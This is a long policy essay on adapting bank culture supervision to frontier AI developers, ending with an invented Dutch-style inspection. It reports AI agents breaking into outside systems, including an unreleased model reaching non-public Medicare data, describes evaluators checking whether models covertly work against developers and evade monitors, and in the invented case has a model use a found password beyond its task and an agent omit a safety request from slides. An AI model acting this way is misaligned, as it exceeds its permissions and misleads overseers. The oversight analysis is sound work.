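The agencies received 36 comments, and some opponents wanted them to withdraw the proposal. Their main argument was that if supervisors can use their strongest powers only once serious harm is likely, they may act too late to prevent it. They also feared that the rule would exclude improbable but disastrous dangers and encourage banks to raise profits at the expense of controls. Some pointed out that the definition courts have relied on since 1966 refers to the "possible consequences" of a practice, which is a lower standard than likely consequences.

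The agencies kept the word "likely" but declined to define it as a probability above 50% or to set a period within which the harm must occur. They argued that examiners could have used the lower standard for matters requiring attention to catch Silicon Valley Bank's problem in time. A large rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022, so examiners could have required the bank to deal with its exposure. The rule would therefore have allowed examiners to act, but they might still not have done so. If they hesitated because they needed too much proof, a stricter standard could make them hesitate longer. However, a bank with three findings instead of 31 would have less excuse for overlooking the most important one.

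Some critics argued that weak policies and procedures give early warning of financial trouble. The agencies replied that the critics had not demonstrated this link and that their claim did not match supervisors' experience. The same objection could be made to supporters of culture supervision, who have no controlled study linking boardroom behaviour to later losses. But the agencies supported their own view with experience rather than data.

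The agencies did not solve the problem of definition either. Both kinds of binding finding, except those for breaches of law, depend on what counts as prudent. Several commenters asked the agencies to clarify the generally accepted standards of prudent operation, and one wanted an official list. The agencies declined and left the question to examiners' judgement, much as DNB relies on judgement to decide whether a board challenges its chief executive enough. They did rule out treating a peer's best practice as the minimum.

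The agencies also criticised examiners for keeping findings open after a bank has fixed the problem, to see whether the fix lasts. In their view, this distracts boards and inflates the number of open findings. APRA took the opposite approach with CBA, keeping half of the capital add-on in place until it was satisfied that the improvements were sustainable. The American agencies did not address when to close a finding in the rule, but may do so once they have experience of the new standards.

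## What supervising the culture of AI developers would require, as of 2026

On 18 June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics on a website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI was evaluating the model as an agent, software that acts on computers by itself to complete a task, and the agent had searched an outside system for answers. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, during a review that followed its agents' attack on the technology firm Hugging Face. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

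Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company's response to the breach "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. He also said people had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Anthropic's agents have also broken into other organisations' systems, although the company told the inquiry it had found no Australian cases.

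These incidents have made it a practical question whether culture supervision could work for AI developers. Kwon's account resembles what happened at CBA, where warnings were slow to reach the people who could act on them. But his account is only an executive's brief explanation after the event. A culture inspector would want to know who heard about the breach in August, who decided to wait and whether anyone objected, and none of that is public.

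In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and an "internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested this claim. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, argues more generally in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms, including how it responds to worrying behaviour, as on the model.

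### Proposals to supervise developers like banks

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes a law that would ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would begin with regular reports on the developer's safety measures and test results. They could also ask for more information and observe internal meetings. Wills notes that bank supervisors can interview employees at all levels. At first, AI supervisors might only pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

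The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* builds on Wills's work. It argues that only banking and nuclear power are supervised this closely because such supervision is expensive, so it makes sense only when accidents do great damage and there are few firms. By the essay's count, there are 54 American nuclear power plants, eight bank groups under the Federal Reserve's fullest supervision, and three to six American companies at the frontier of AI. The essay also argues that the worst dangers are likely to arise while a developer is using a model internally, so tests around a release come too late. The Medicare breach supports this point, because the model was unreleased.

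Other proposals borrow different parts of financial regulation. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes adapting the buffers and stress tests introduced after the 2008 crisis to address risks that build up at several developers at once. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body modelled on FINRA, which brokers fund and a public regulator oversees. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. Their approval is unsurprising, since an industry body would probably give developers more influence over their supervisor than banks have over theirs.

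These proposals cover supervision in general. Wills's powers would give a supervisor most of the access that DNB's inspectors use, but the supervisor could examine only test results and never find out whether staff are afraid to object. Supervising culture would require seven things, most of which bank supervisors already had when they began supervising it.

### A legal mandate

DNB can examine how a bank's board behaves because Dutch law requires banks to hold a licence and run their business soundly, whereas no AI developer needs a licence to train a model.

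The European Union has the closest equivalent. Since August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. It can also test the models, order a developer to restrict or withdraw one, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice from July 2025, which includes a measure on "healthy risk culture". Signatories should promote this culture from the top, let staff challenge decisions about risk, and give those who assess risk enough independence. One suggested sign of success is that staff say in an anonymous survey that they are comfortable raising concerns.

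This measure closely resembles the Financial Stability Board's indicators of 2014. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused, and the code does not provide for outsiders to inspect a signatory's culture. The European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission could use this questioning to ask how warnings were passed on inside the companies as well as how the software failed.

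In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (compared in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's will in January 2027. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* reports that Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, and that Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. An auditor can check whether a company followed its published framework but, if the documents are in order, would have little basis for criticising executives who never contradict their chief executive.

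The main federal arrangement is the White House accord of September 2026, which is voluntary. Members of Congress have put forward three bills that would go further, all with a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a government power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Who would evaluate models | What sets it apart |
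|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities may grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A licence for each advanced model before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

None of the three has become law. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require "meaningful human oversight" of a developer's work, which seems the closest any of them comes to supervising how people make decisions. A mandate to supervise culture would need something broader, such as a duty to organise the company so that it identifies and controls serious risks.

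### A right to enter and interview

A bank that refuses its supervisor an interview or a place at a board meeting endangers its relationship with the authority that licenses it. AI developers, by contrast, decide for themselves whom to admit. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

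Anthropic has begun to give such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the team will publish its risk assessments (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms of two of the agreements, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describes all four.

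| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Known scale |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor models | Two assessments |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
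| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Not published |

All four study models and the tests and safeguards around them. None has the task of finding out how OpenAI's leaders make decisions, although Apollo may learn something about this when it looks at how the company uses its models internally.

The terms would make a culture inspection very difficult. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards exist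 yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for choosing capable partners without being forced to, but thinks the arrangement falls well short of Altman's promise.

These limits are a nuisance when testing a model, but they would be much worse for studying culture, because inspectors need to hear from people whom the leadership would not have chosen. Apollo also can't publish anything based on employee discussions unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. This protects OpenAI against errors and gossip. But if several employees told an assessor that a certain executive punishes objections, there might be no document to prove it, and the assessor could then publish the finding only if OpenAI confirmed the criticism of its own management.

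European financial law could provide a stronger right of access. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets financial authorities oversee technology companies on which banks and insurers depend heavily. They can enter a designated company's premises, summon its representatives to give explanations and interview anyone else who consents. Officials at a meeting in Paris on 2 December 2026 expected this oversight to extend to specialist AI developers, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). The law is meant to keep financial services running, so inspectors would have to link a weakness in culture to a risk of disruption. Slow reporting of a security breach would probably qualify, but a dispute about the long-term dangers of a new model might not.

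### Protected confidentiality

AI developers have no depositors who might start a run, so a supervisor could publish far more about them than about a bank. But developers have other reasons for secrecy. Anthropic says some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

Wills warns that hackers would target supervisors who hold developers' secrets. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* suggests that supervisors examine the inner workings of models only at the company's offices. Culture inspectors would face less of this risk, because they need minutes, messages and conversations rather than the model itself. But messages between researchers can contain technical secrets, so the inspectors would still need secure systems.

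The people who talk to inspectors need protection too. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were "afraid to speak", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whichever account is correct, employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will say less.

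Under a proper supervisory law, an employee could answer a supervisor's questions without breaching the employer's rules, and the supervisor could keep the employee's name from the company. A private evaluator under contract cannot free employees from those rules unless the company agrees. Evaluators have one advantage over DNB in that they can disclose what they were not allowed to see. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

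### A standing supervisor who knows the firm

Each large euro-area bank has a joint supervisory team. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight largest American bank groups, according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*. Such teams get to know a bank's people and habits, and they stay after a culture inspection ends.

DNB needed to see the same banks several times over years to judge whether their leaders had changed. AI developers have no comparable arrangement with outside reviewers. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce last from six weeks to four months, which is long enough to examine a training run but not to judge change of that kind. Anthropic has worked with METR on several reviews over the past year, which is closer to a continuing relationship.

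The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and told developers to report incidents (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). New York's law sets up an office for frontier developers inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. That office might be the first in America to have both a continuing duty towards AI developers and colleagues who know bank supervision.

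The White House accord leaves most of the work to the companies. The signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. An independent committee of each company's board is to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Folha de Pernambuco's *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* (2026) reports that the companies will coordinate through their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, and have yet to develop standards for the audits. A board committee could become a useful contact for a future supervisor, but having one does not guarantee good oversight, since CBA also had committees for audit and risk.

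Supervisors who spend years with one company may adopt its point of view or hope for a job there. Wills's remedies include moving supervisors to another company at least every five years, making them wait several years before joining a company they have supervised, and comparing several companies on one subject. OpenAI's agreements also provide for disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Rotation would be hard to keep up with only a handful of developers, since a supervisor would soon have worked with all of them.

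### Qualified staff

A culture team for AI developers could be small. At DNB's rate of up to one specialist-year per inspection, inspecting six developers every year would take about six people, fewer than DNB employed. Permanent supervisory teams for six developers would require 90 to 120 people at the Federal Reserve's 15 to 20 staff per institution.

Current efforts fall far short of that number. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, said of METR's work at Anthropic that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and contrasted the team with the resident examiners at large banks (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expected such a team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. The comparison is fair for an audit of the whole company, but a smaller team can investigate one narrow question.

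Pay is the usual obstacle to hiring. Wills accepts that governments cannot match developers' salaries and hopes that public service and real authority will attract people anyway. The problem is smaller for culture inspectors, because organisational psychologists earn less than AI researchers. But like DNB's psychologists, the inspectors would depend on specialists for technical judgements. The supervisor would therefore have to hire a few AI specialists or borrow them from evaluators, whose own funding is uncertain. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that nobody has settled who will pay for evaluators' work.

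### A graduated sanction

AI developers hold no prudential capital, so their supervisor would need to replace the Australian capital add-on with another penalty that it can impose in steps and withdraw.

Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $40 billion. It pays investors 15% a year for capital, can earn 4% on safe assets, and expects its next model to bring in an extra $500 million a month. The main substitutes would then compare roughly as follows:

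| Substitute | Example | Cost to the developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on release | A new model waits three months | Up to $1.5 billion | The company can still use the model internally |
| Limit on training | No larger training run until repairs are complete | Unknown, but it grows as rivals advance | Supervisors must be able to measure computing power |
| Reserve | $1 billion in safe assets, released after repairs | $110 million a year | The danger stays the same |
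| Compulsory insurance | Cover for damage to outsiders | The premium | Insurers have little past data for setting a price |
| Fine | 3% of turnover, the EU maximum | $1.2 billion, once | It usually requires a proven breach |

The American government has already limited releases of AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to restrict its next one. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. These cases show that the government can stop a release quickly, but a developer could not know in advance what would trigger the order or end it.

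The closest substitute for the Federal Reserve's growth limit on Wells Fargo is a limit on training. The SAFE AI Act would let the government impose one by limiting the growth of capabilities or the resources that go into a model. This would suit the risk better than delaying release, because the OpenAI model that entered the Medicare site had not been released. But it would be a drastic response to a finding that executives don't listen.

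A reserve is the closest equivalent to the Australian add-on. It is small, reversible and public, and it would help a company's safety staff argue for funding. On the assumptions above, it would cost about 0.3% of revenue, so its effect would depend mostly on publicity, as in Australia. It could also pay for some damage to outsiders, but not for a catastrophe.

Compulsory insurance would give insurers a reason to check a developer's controls. If a law made developers liable for harm their models cause to third parties, as the SAFE AI Act would, insurers would have to estimate that risk and might charge a careless developer more. But they would also cap their payouts, so premiums would reflect the risk of moderate accidents better than that of the worst ones.

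Fines differ greatly by jurisdiction. California's law allows up to $1 million per violation, which this developer would earn in about 13 minutes. Under DORA, a company that does not cooperate can be charged up to 1% of its average daily turnover each day for up to six months. For this developer, that would be up to about $1.1 million a day, or $200 million in total. Because the charge stops when the company complies, it suits cases where a company refuses to hand over documents or admit inspectors.

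A supervisor could sensibly respond to weak culture itself with a public reserve first, and limit a developer's training only if it leaves serious problems unfixed. Both measures would need a statute, because the state laws and the accord provide for neither.

### An agreed harm

Bank supervisors know they are trying to prevent insolvency, the cheating of customers and money laundering, even if they disagree about how culture contributes to them. Each of these leaves numerical evidence. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* acknowledges that AI has no agreed measure of a model's safety. People in the industry also disagree about how likely the most serious dangers are, so a supervisor who told a board that it had become complacent about human extinction would soon be arguing with it about how likely extinction is.

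A supervisor could start more modestly, with incidents like those of 2026. Developers, governments and critics all accept that an agent should not enter other people's systems without permission, and that the victim should be told quickly if one does. A supervisor could record how long a company takes to discover a breach, tell its senior managers and notify the victim. In the Medicare case, notification came 84 days after the breach began. After OpenAI began to monitor training in real time, it told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to Kwon.

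These times resemble the figures on overdue audit findings that exposed CBA, and they relate directly to how people inside the company handle bad news. Counting incidents would be less reliable, because a company that spent nothing on searching for them would find fewer and appear safer. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for past incidents.

Even with quick notification, supervisors would learn little about whether a developer is taking reckless risks with its next model. They could approach that question indirectly. A central banker's speech of May 2026, published by the BIS (Bank for International Settlements), describes oversight in which supervisors use a company's own management and systems to ensure that it follows the rules. Supervisors of an AI developer could check whether it followed its own safety policy, and who argued against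 any exception. They would not have to settle how dangerous the model is, but a company with a lax policy would pass easily.

### Objections to the transfer

The most obvious objection is that supervision is too slow. A Dutch inspection takes months, and an AI developer may have trained a new model by the time it receives the report. Even the SAFE AI Act would delay most of its measures for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call a "very, very long wait". Wills sees the pace of change as a reason for supervision, because a supervisor with discretion can adapt when fixed rules go out of date. He is probably right about culture, since a habit of keeping bad news from the chief executive can outlast several models. But fast growth brings in new managers and staff, so supervisors would need to recheck their findings more often than at a bank.

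Giving supervisors discretion is a problem when outsiders cannot see how they use it. *From Principles to Rules*, a 2024 proposal by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, favours close oversight and suggests it might even make sense for some regulators to work permanently in developers' offices. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills acknowledges that supervisors can have real power with limited accountability, though he thinks they often use it effectively. He also warns that they could make arbitrary decisions and hold back useful inventions. These dangers are greater when supervisors assess culture, because the evidence is largely what people say about one another.

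The evidence from banking is also weak, and studying AI developers would do little to strengthen it. A fair test of culture inspections would need dozens of companies with inspections and dozens without, but there are only a few frontier developers. Close supervision is affordable with so few companies, but its effects would be almost impossible to measure. At best, a supervisor could compare each company with its own past.

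Political resistance may matter more than any of this. CNBC reports that President Trump has praised AI executives for "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he will leave safety largely to the companies. Critics told CNBC that this is like asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. Congress would also be asking a new agency to supervise governance at AI developers when two American bank regulators have narrowed their own supervision of governance at banks.

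A narrower duty to report AI-related security incidents is more likely to be adopted. Australia is considering making such reports mandatory, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome such a rule. The rule would give a later supervisor a reliable record of when each company learned of a problem and when it told anyone.

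## How a Dutch-style inspection of an AI developer could run

The following inspection is invented, including the developer, the people, the figures and the findings. The example assumes that a law already lets a supervisor enter the company, read its records and interview its staff in confidence.

The developer has 900 employees, of whom 400 build, test or release models. Its regular supervisors have noticed that it almost never postpones a release, although its safety team often reports problems, so they ask for a culture inspection. The inspection team consists of two organisational psychologists, an engineer who has tested AI models, and one of the regular supervisors.

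### Tracing one release

The inspectors begin with the company's organisation chart, safety policy and pay rules. They then choose a decision that calculation alone could not settle, as DNB does at banks. It concerns a model that the company released a week after a worrying test:

- **Monday.** Engineers test the model as an agent on office tasks. In 6 of 200 runs (3%), it finds a password in a file and uses it to open a system outside its task.
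- **Tuesday.** The safety team writes a memo saying that it does not know why this happened. It asks for ten working days to find out.
- **Wednesday.** Other engineers add a filter to block such attempts. They repeat the test 50 times and see none.
- **Thursday.** The release committee, which the chief executive chairs, approves the model in a 40-minute meeting.
- **The next Monday.** The company releases the model. Two days later, the board's safety committee gets a one-line summary of the test.

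The inspectors want to know what happens to a safety concern between the person who finds it and the people who decide on the release. They explain this to the executives at an opening meeting and request these documents:

- the test results and the model's logs
- the safety team's memo, including drafts
- the release committee's slides and minutes
- that week's chat messages about the model
- the summary for the board
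- every request to delay a release in the past year, with the reply

A bank inspector would ask for much the same material, apart from the test results and logs. But the minutes fill only half a page, and most of the discussion took place in chat. The slides describe the problem as resolved and leave out the request for ten days.

A psychologist could spot that omission, but the inspection needs the engineer to recognise that 50 repeat runs were too few. If the filter had done nothing and the model still misbehaved in 3% of runs, the chance of seeing no cases in 50 runs would be 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%. The safety team therefore had good reason to want more time.

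### Interviews, a survey and a meeting

The inspectors interview 20 people: five executives, seven members of the safety team, the four engineers who ran the test, three product managers and the director who chairs the board's safety committee. They adapt questions from DNB's brochure, such as whether the committee distinguished assumptions from facts and how informal conversations fed into the formal meeting. They also ask each person to describe what they did that week. DNB compares this approach to the critical incident technique, a method from the 1950s in which interviewees recount a particular event.

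All five executives say anyone can ask to delay a release. But the chat messages show that the chief executive and the head of product settled the date on Wednesday evening, before the committee met. The director says nobody told her about the request for ten days.

The inspectors also send a short anonymous survey to the 400 people who work on models, and 260 of them (65%) reply:

| Statement | Agreed |
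|---|---|
| I know how to report a safety concern | 213 (82%) |
| My manager passes on bad news without softening it | 143 (55%) |
| I have enough time to check results before a release | 122 (47%) |
| I could ask to delay a release without harming my prospects | 107 (41%) |
| If I reported a concern, I would hear what happened to it | 96 (37%) |

Finally, two inspectors observe the release committee as it discusses the next model. The meeting lasts 50 minutes, of which the head of product speaks for 19 and the head of safety for four. When the head of safety mentions a remaining doubt, the chief executive asks whether it is a reason to stop the release, yes or no. She says no, and the committee moves on. She later tells the inspectors that she had wanted another week, but that "stop" had seemed too strong a word.

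### A survey figure that contradicts the executives

The executives' account is hard to reconcile with the 41% of respondents who thought they could safely ask for a delay. The inspectors first check whether the figure could be low because unhappy employees were more likely to reply. Even if all 140 employees who did not reply would have agreed with the statement, the total agreeing would be 247 out of 400, or 62%, so at least 38% would not have agreed.

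Next, the inspectors look at what happened to employees who asked for more time before a release. The company made ten release decisions in the past year, and the safety team requested more time before six of them. The executives granted one request, allowing three extra days. Seven employees had signed the requests. None lost their job or had their pay cut, and two were promoted.

Because the survey was anonymous, the inspectors cannot ask respondents what they meant. They invite anyone who worked on a release to talk to them away from the office, and 11 people come. Nine say they worry about the product managers, who keep a list naming "blockers", and about the annual pay review, which counts releases delivered on time. They do not expect the executives to punish them. The inspectors obtain the list and the review form, and both match the descriptions.

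The executives and staff had been answering different questions. The executives meant that the rules let anyone ask and that they had punished nobody for asking, and the records support both claims. The staff meant that asking annoyed colleagues, might count against them and rarely worked. The inspectors conclude that people report concerns, but that the concerns are weakened before they reach the decision-makers. The documents, interviews, survey and observed meeting all support this conclusion.

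### The orange rating and the follow-up

Colleagues from outside the team then challenge the findings. One of them, an AI engineer, points out that the filter may have worked. The inspectors agree they cannot tell, so they delete from their draft a sentence that called the release unsafe. Their finding is about how the company decided, and it would stand even if the model never caused harm.

They choose an orange rating because the weakness is serious but has not led to any known damage, and because the executives accept the evidence. If the chief executive had dismissed the records and insisted there was no problem, they would probably have chosen red.

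The inspectors explain what has to improve and leave the company to propose how. DNB holds that people change their behaviour in response to signals such as rewards, by imitating others and by reasoning, and that relying on just one of these is less effective. The company's plan uses all three:

- Product managers give up the list of names, and the pay review stops counting releases.
- The chief executive asks for the best case against each release and gives his own opinion last.
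- The executives and the safety team meet every quarter to re-examine one past decision.

The company also agrees to send safety memos unedited to the release committee and the director before each decision, and to record its reasons whenever it refuses a delay. The inspectors will observe the next three release meetings, check these records and repeat the survey after six months. They do not set a target for the number of delays, because the company could meet it by postponing harmless releases.

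### What carries over from banks

| Part of the inspection | At a bank | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Opening meeting, tracing one decision, challenge sessions and rating | Standard practice | Unchanged |
| Observing a meeting | Usually the board | Unchanged, though the release committee may matter more than the board |
| Judging whether an objection was sound | Banking specialists use established measures of risk | Needs AI engineers, who have no agreed measure of safety |
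| Reconstructing a decision | Inspectors read board papers and minutes | Breaks down when people decide within days, mostly in chat |
| Confidential interviews | Directors may fear for their suitability tests | Breaks down when staff fear for their shares or jobs |
| Finding out why someone acted | Inspectors ask the person | Breaks down when an AI agent did the work |

### Decisions within days

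The invented company took three days to get from a worrying test to an approval. Real developers have also worked quickly. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had recently given the people who test its models for risks just days to do so, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. These figures cover only testing, and the decision that follows could be quicker still. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson referred it to the company's updated safety framework.

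Developers that work quickly leave inspectors with fewer documents. There may also be no single employee who knows how a whole decision was made. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed", and that they could never tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. Inspectors would therefore have to interview more people about each decision, and the supervisor would need to require developers to keep their chat messages.

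The findings would also go out of date sooner, but frequent releases would give inspectors more decisions to study. A bank's board may make only one large acquisition in several years, whereas inspectors at the invented developer could compare ten similar decisions from a single year and see whether the same people always gave way.

### Employees with shares to lose

AI developers pay many employees partly in equity (shares or similar stakes), which vests, or becomes theirs, over time. OpenAI once had exit papers under which leavers could lose even vested equity, possibly worth millions of dollars, if they refused to sign an agreement not to disclose information or criticise the company. *OpenAI changes exit contracts so employees can leave without having equity revoked* (Davies, 2024) reports that Altman confirmed this in May 2024 but said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. According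 to Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees*, OpenAI soon dropped the clause and released former staff from it, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual.

Some contracts at Google DeepMind in Britain still ban employees for life from criticising the company. In autumn 2026 Google told staff that it would not enforce the ban against people who leave, and it removed the post-employment part from new hires' contracts, but existing contracts did not change. British law already voids such terms where they would prevent public-interest whistleblowing, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. One employee doubted that the ban was enforceable but feared it would silence colleagues anyway.

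A law that lets staff speak to inspectors would deal with these clauses, but it would not protect unvested equity. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI, said the company's shares vest only after six months and that he had left after four. Employees waiting for their shares to vest have a strong reason to avoid trouble, and a company that dismisses them for speaking to inspectors can always claim it did so for something else.

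The dismissals at OpenAI in October show how hard it is to establish the real reason for a dismissal. Tomek Korbak, one of the three employees, wrote that OpenAI gave him its reason only orally. OpenAI said that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The three replied that they had acted "within the working norms of the time", as Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports. A culture inspector would want to examine a gap between written policy and accepted practice, but employees may be afraid to describe it if they could be disciplined for following the practice.

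DNB's inspectors work from verbatim interview notes and collect quotations from them. At an AI developer, one technical detail in a quotation could identify the speaker to colleagues. Inspectors could paraphrase instead, choose interviewees themselves and interview more people than they need, so that executives cannot guess who said what. If the company dismissed an interviewee within the following year, the supervisor could also require it to justify the dismissal in writing.

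### Work that AI agents do

Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude writes 80% of its code and that human code review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Agents are also getting better at research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems try to reproduce the results of published papers by rerunning the analysis. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later.

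Suppose an AI agent wrote the slides in the invented example and did not mention that the safety team had asked for ten days. Nobody meant to hide the request, and the head of product approved the slides without reading the memo. Interviewing the agent would be of little use, because the reason it gave might not be the real one. The inspectors would instead ask why the busy head of product trusted the slides and whether anyone was responsible for checking them.

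The inspectors could also repeat the event, which is impossible with people. They give the agent the same memo and instructions 20 times, and in 13 of those runs it leaves out the request for more time. When they add an instruction to include every such request, it never leaves the request out. This is better evidence of a cause than an interview could provide, but the test needs an engineer and the original version of the agent. If the company has replaced that version, the inspectors would be testing a different one.
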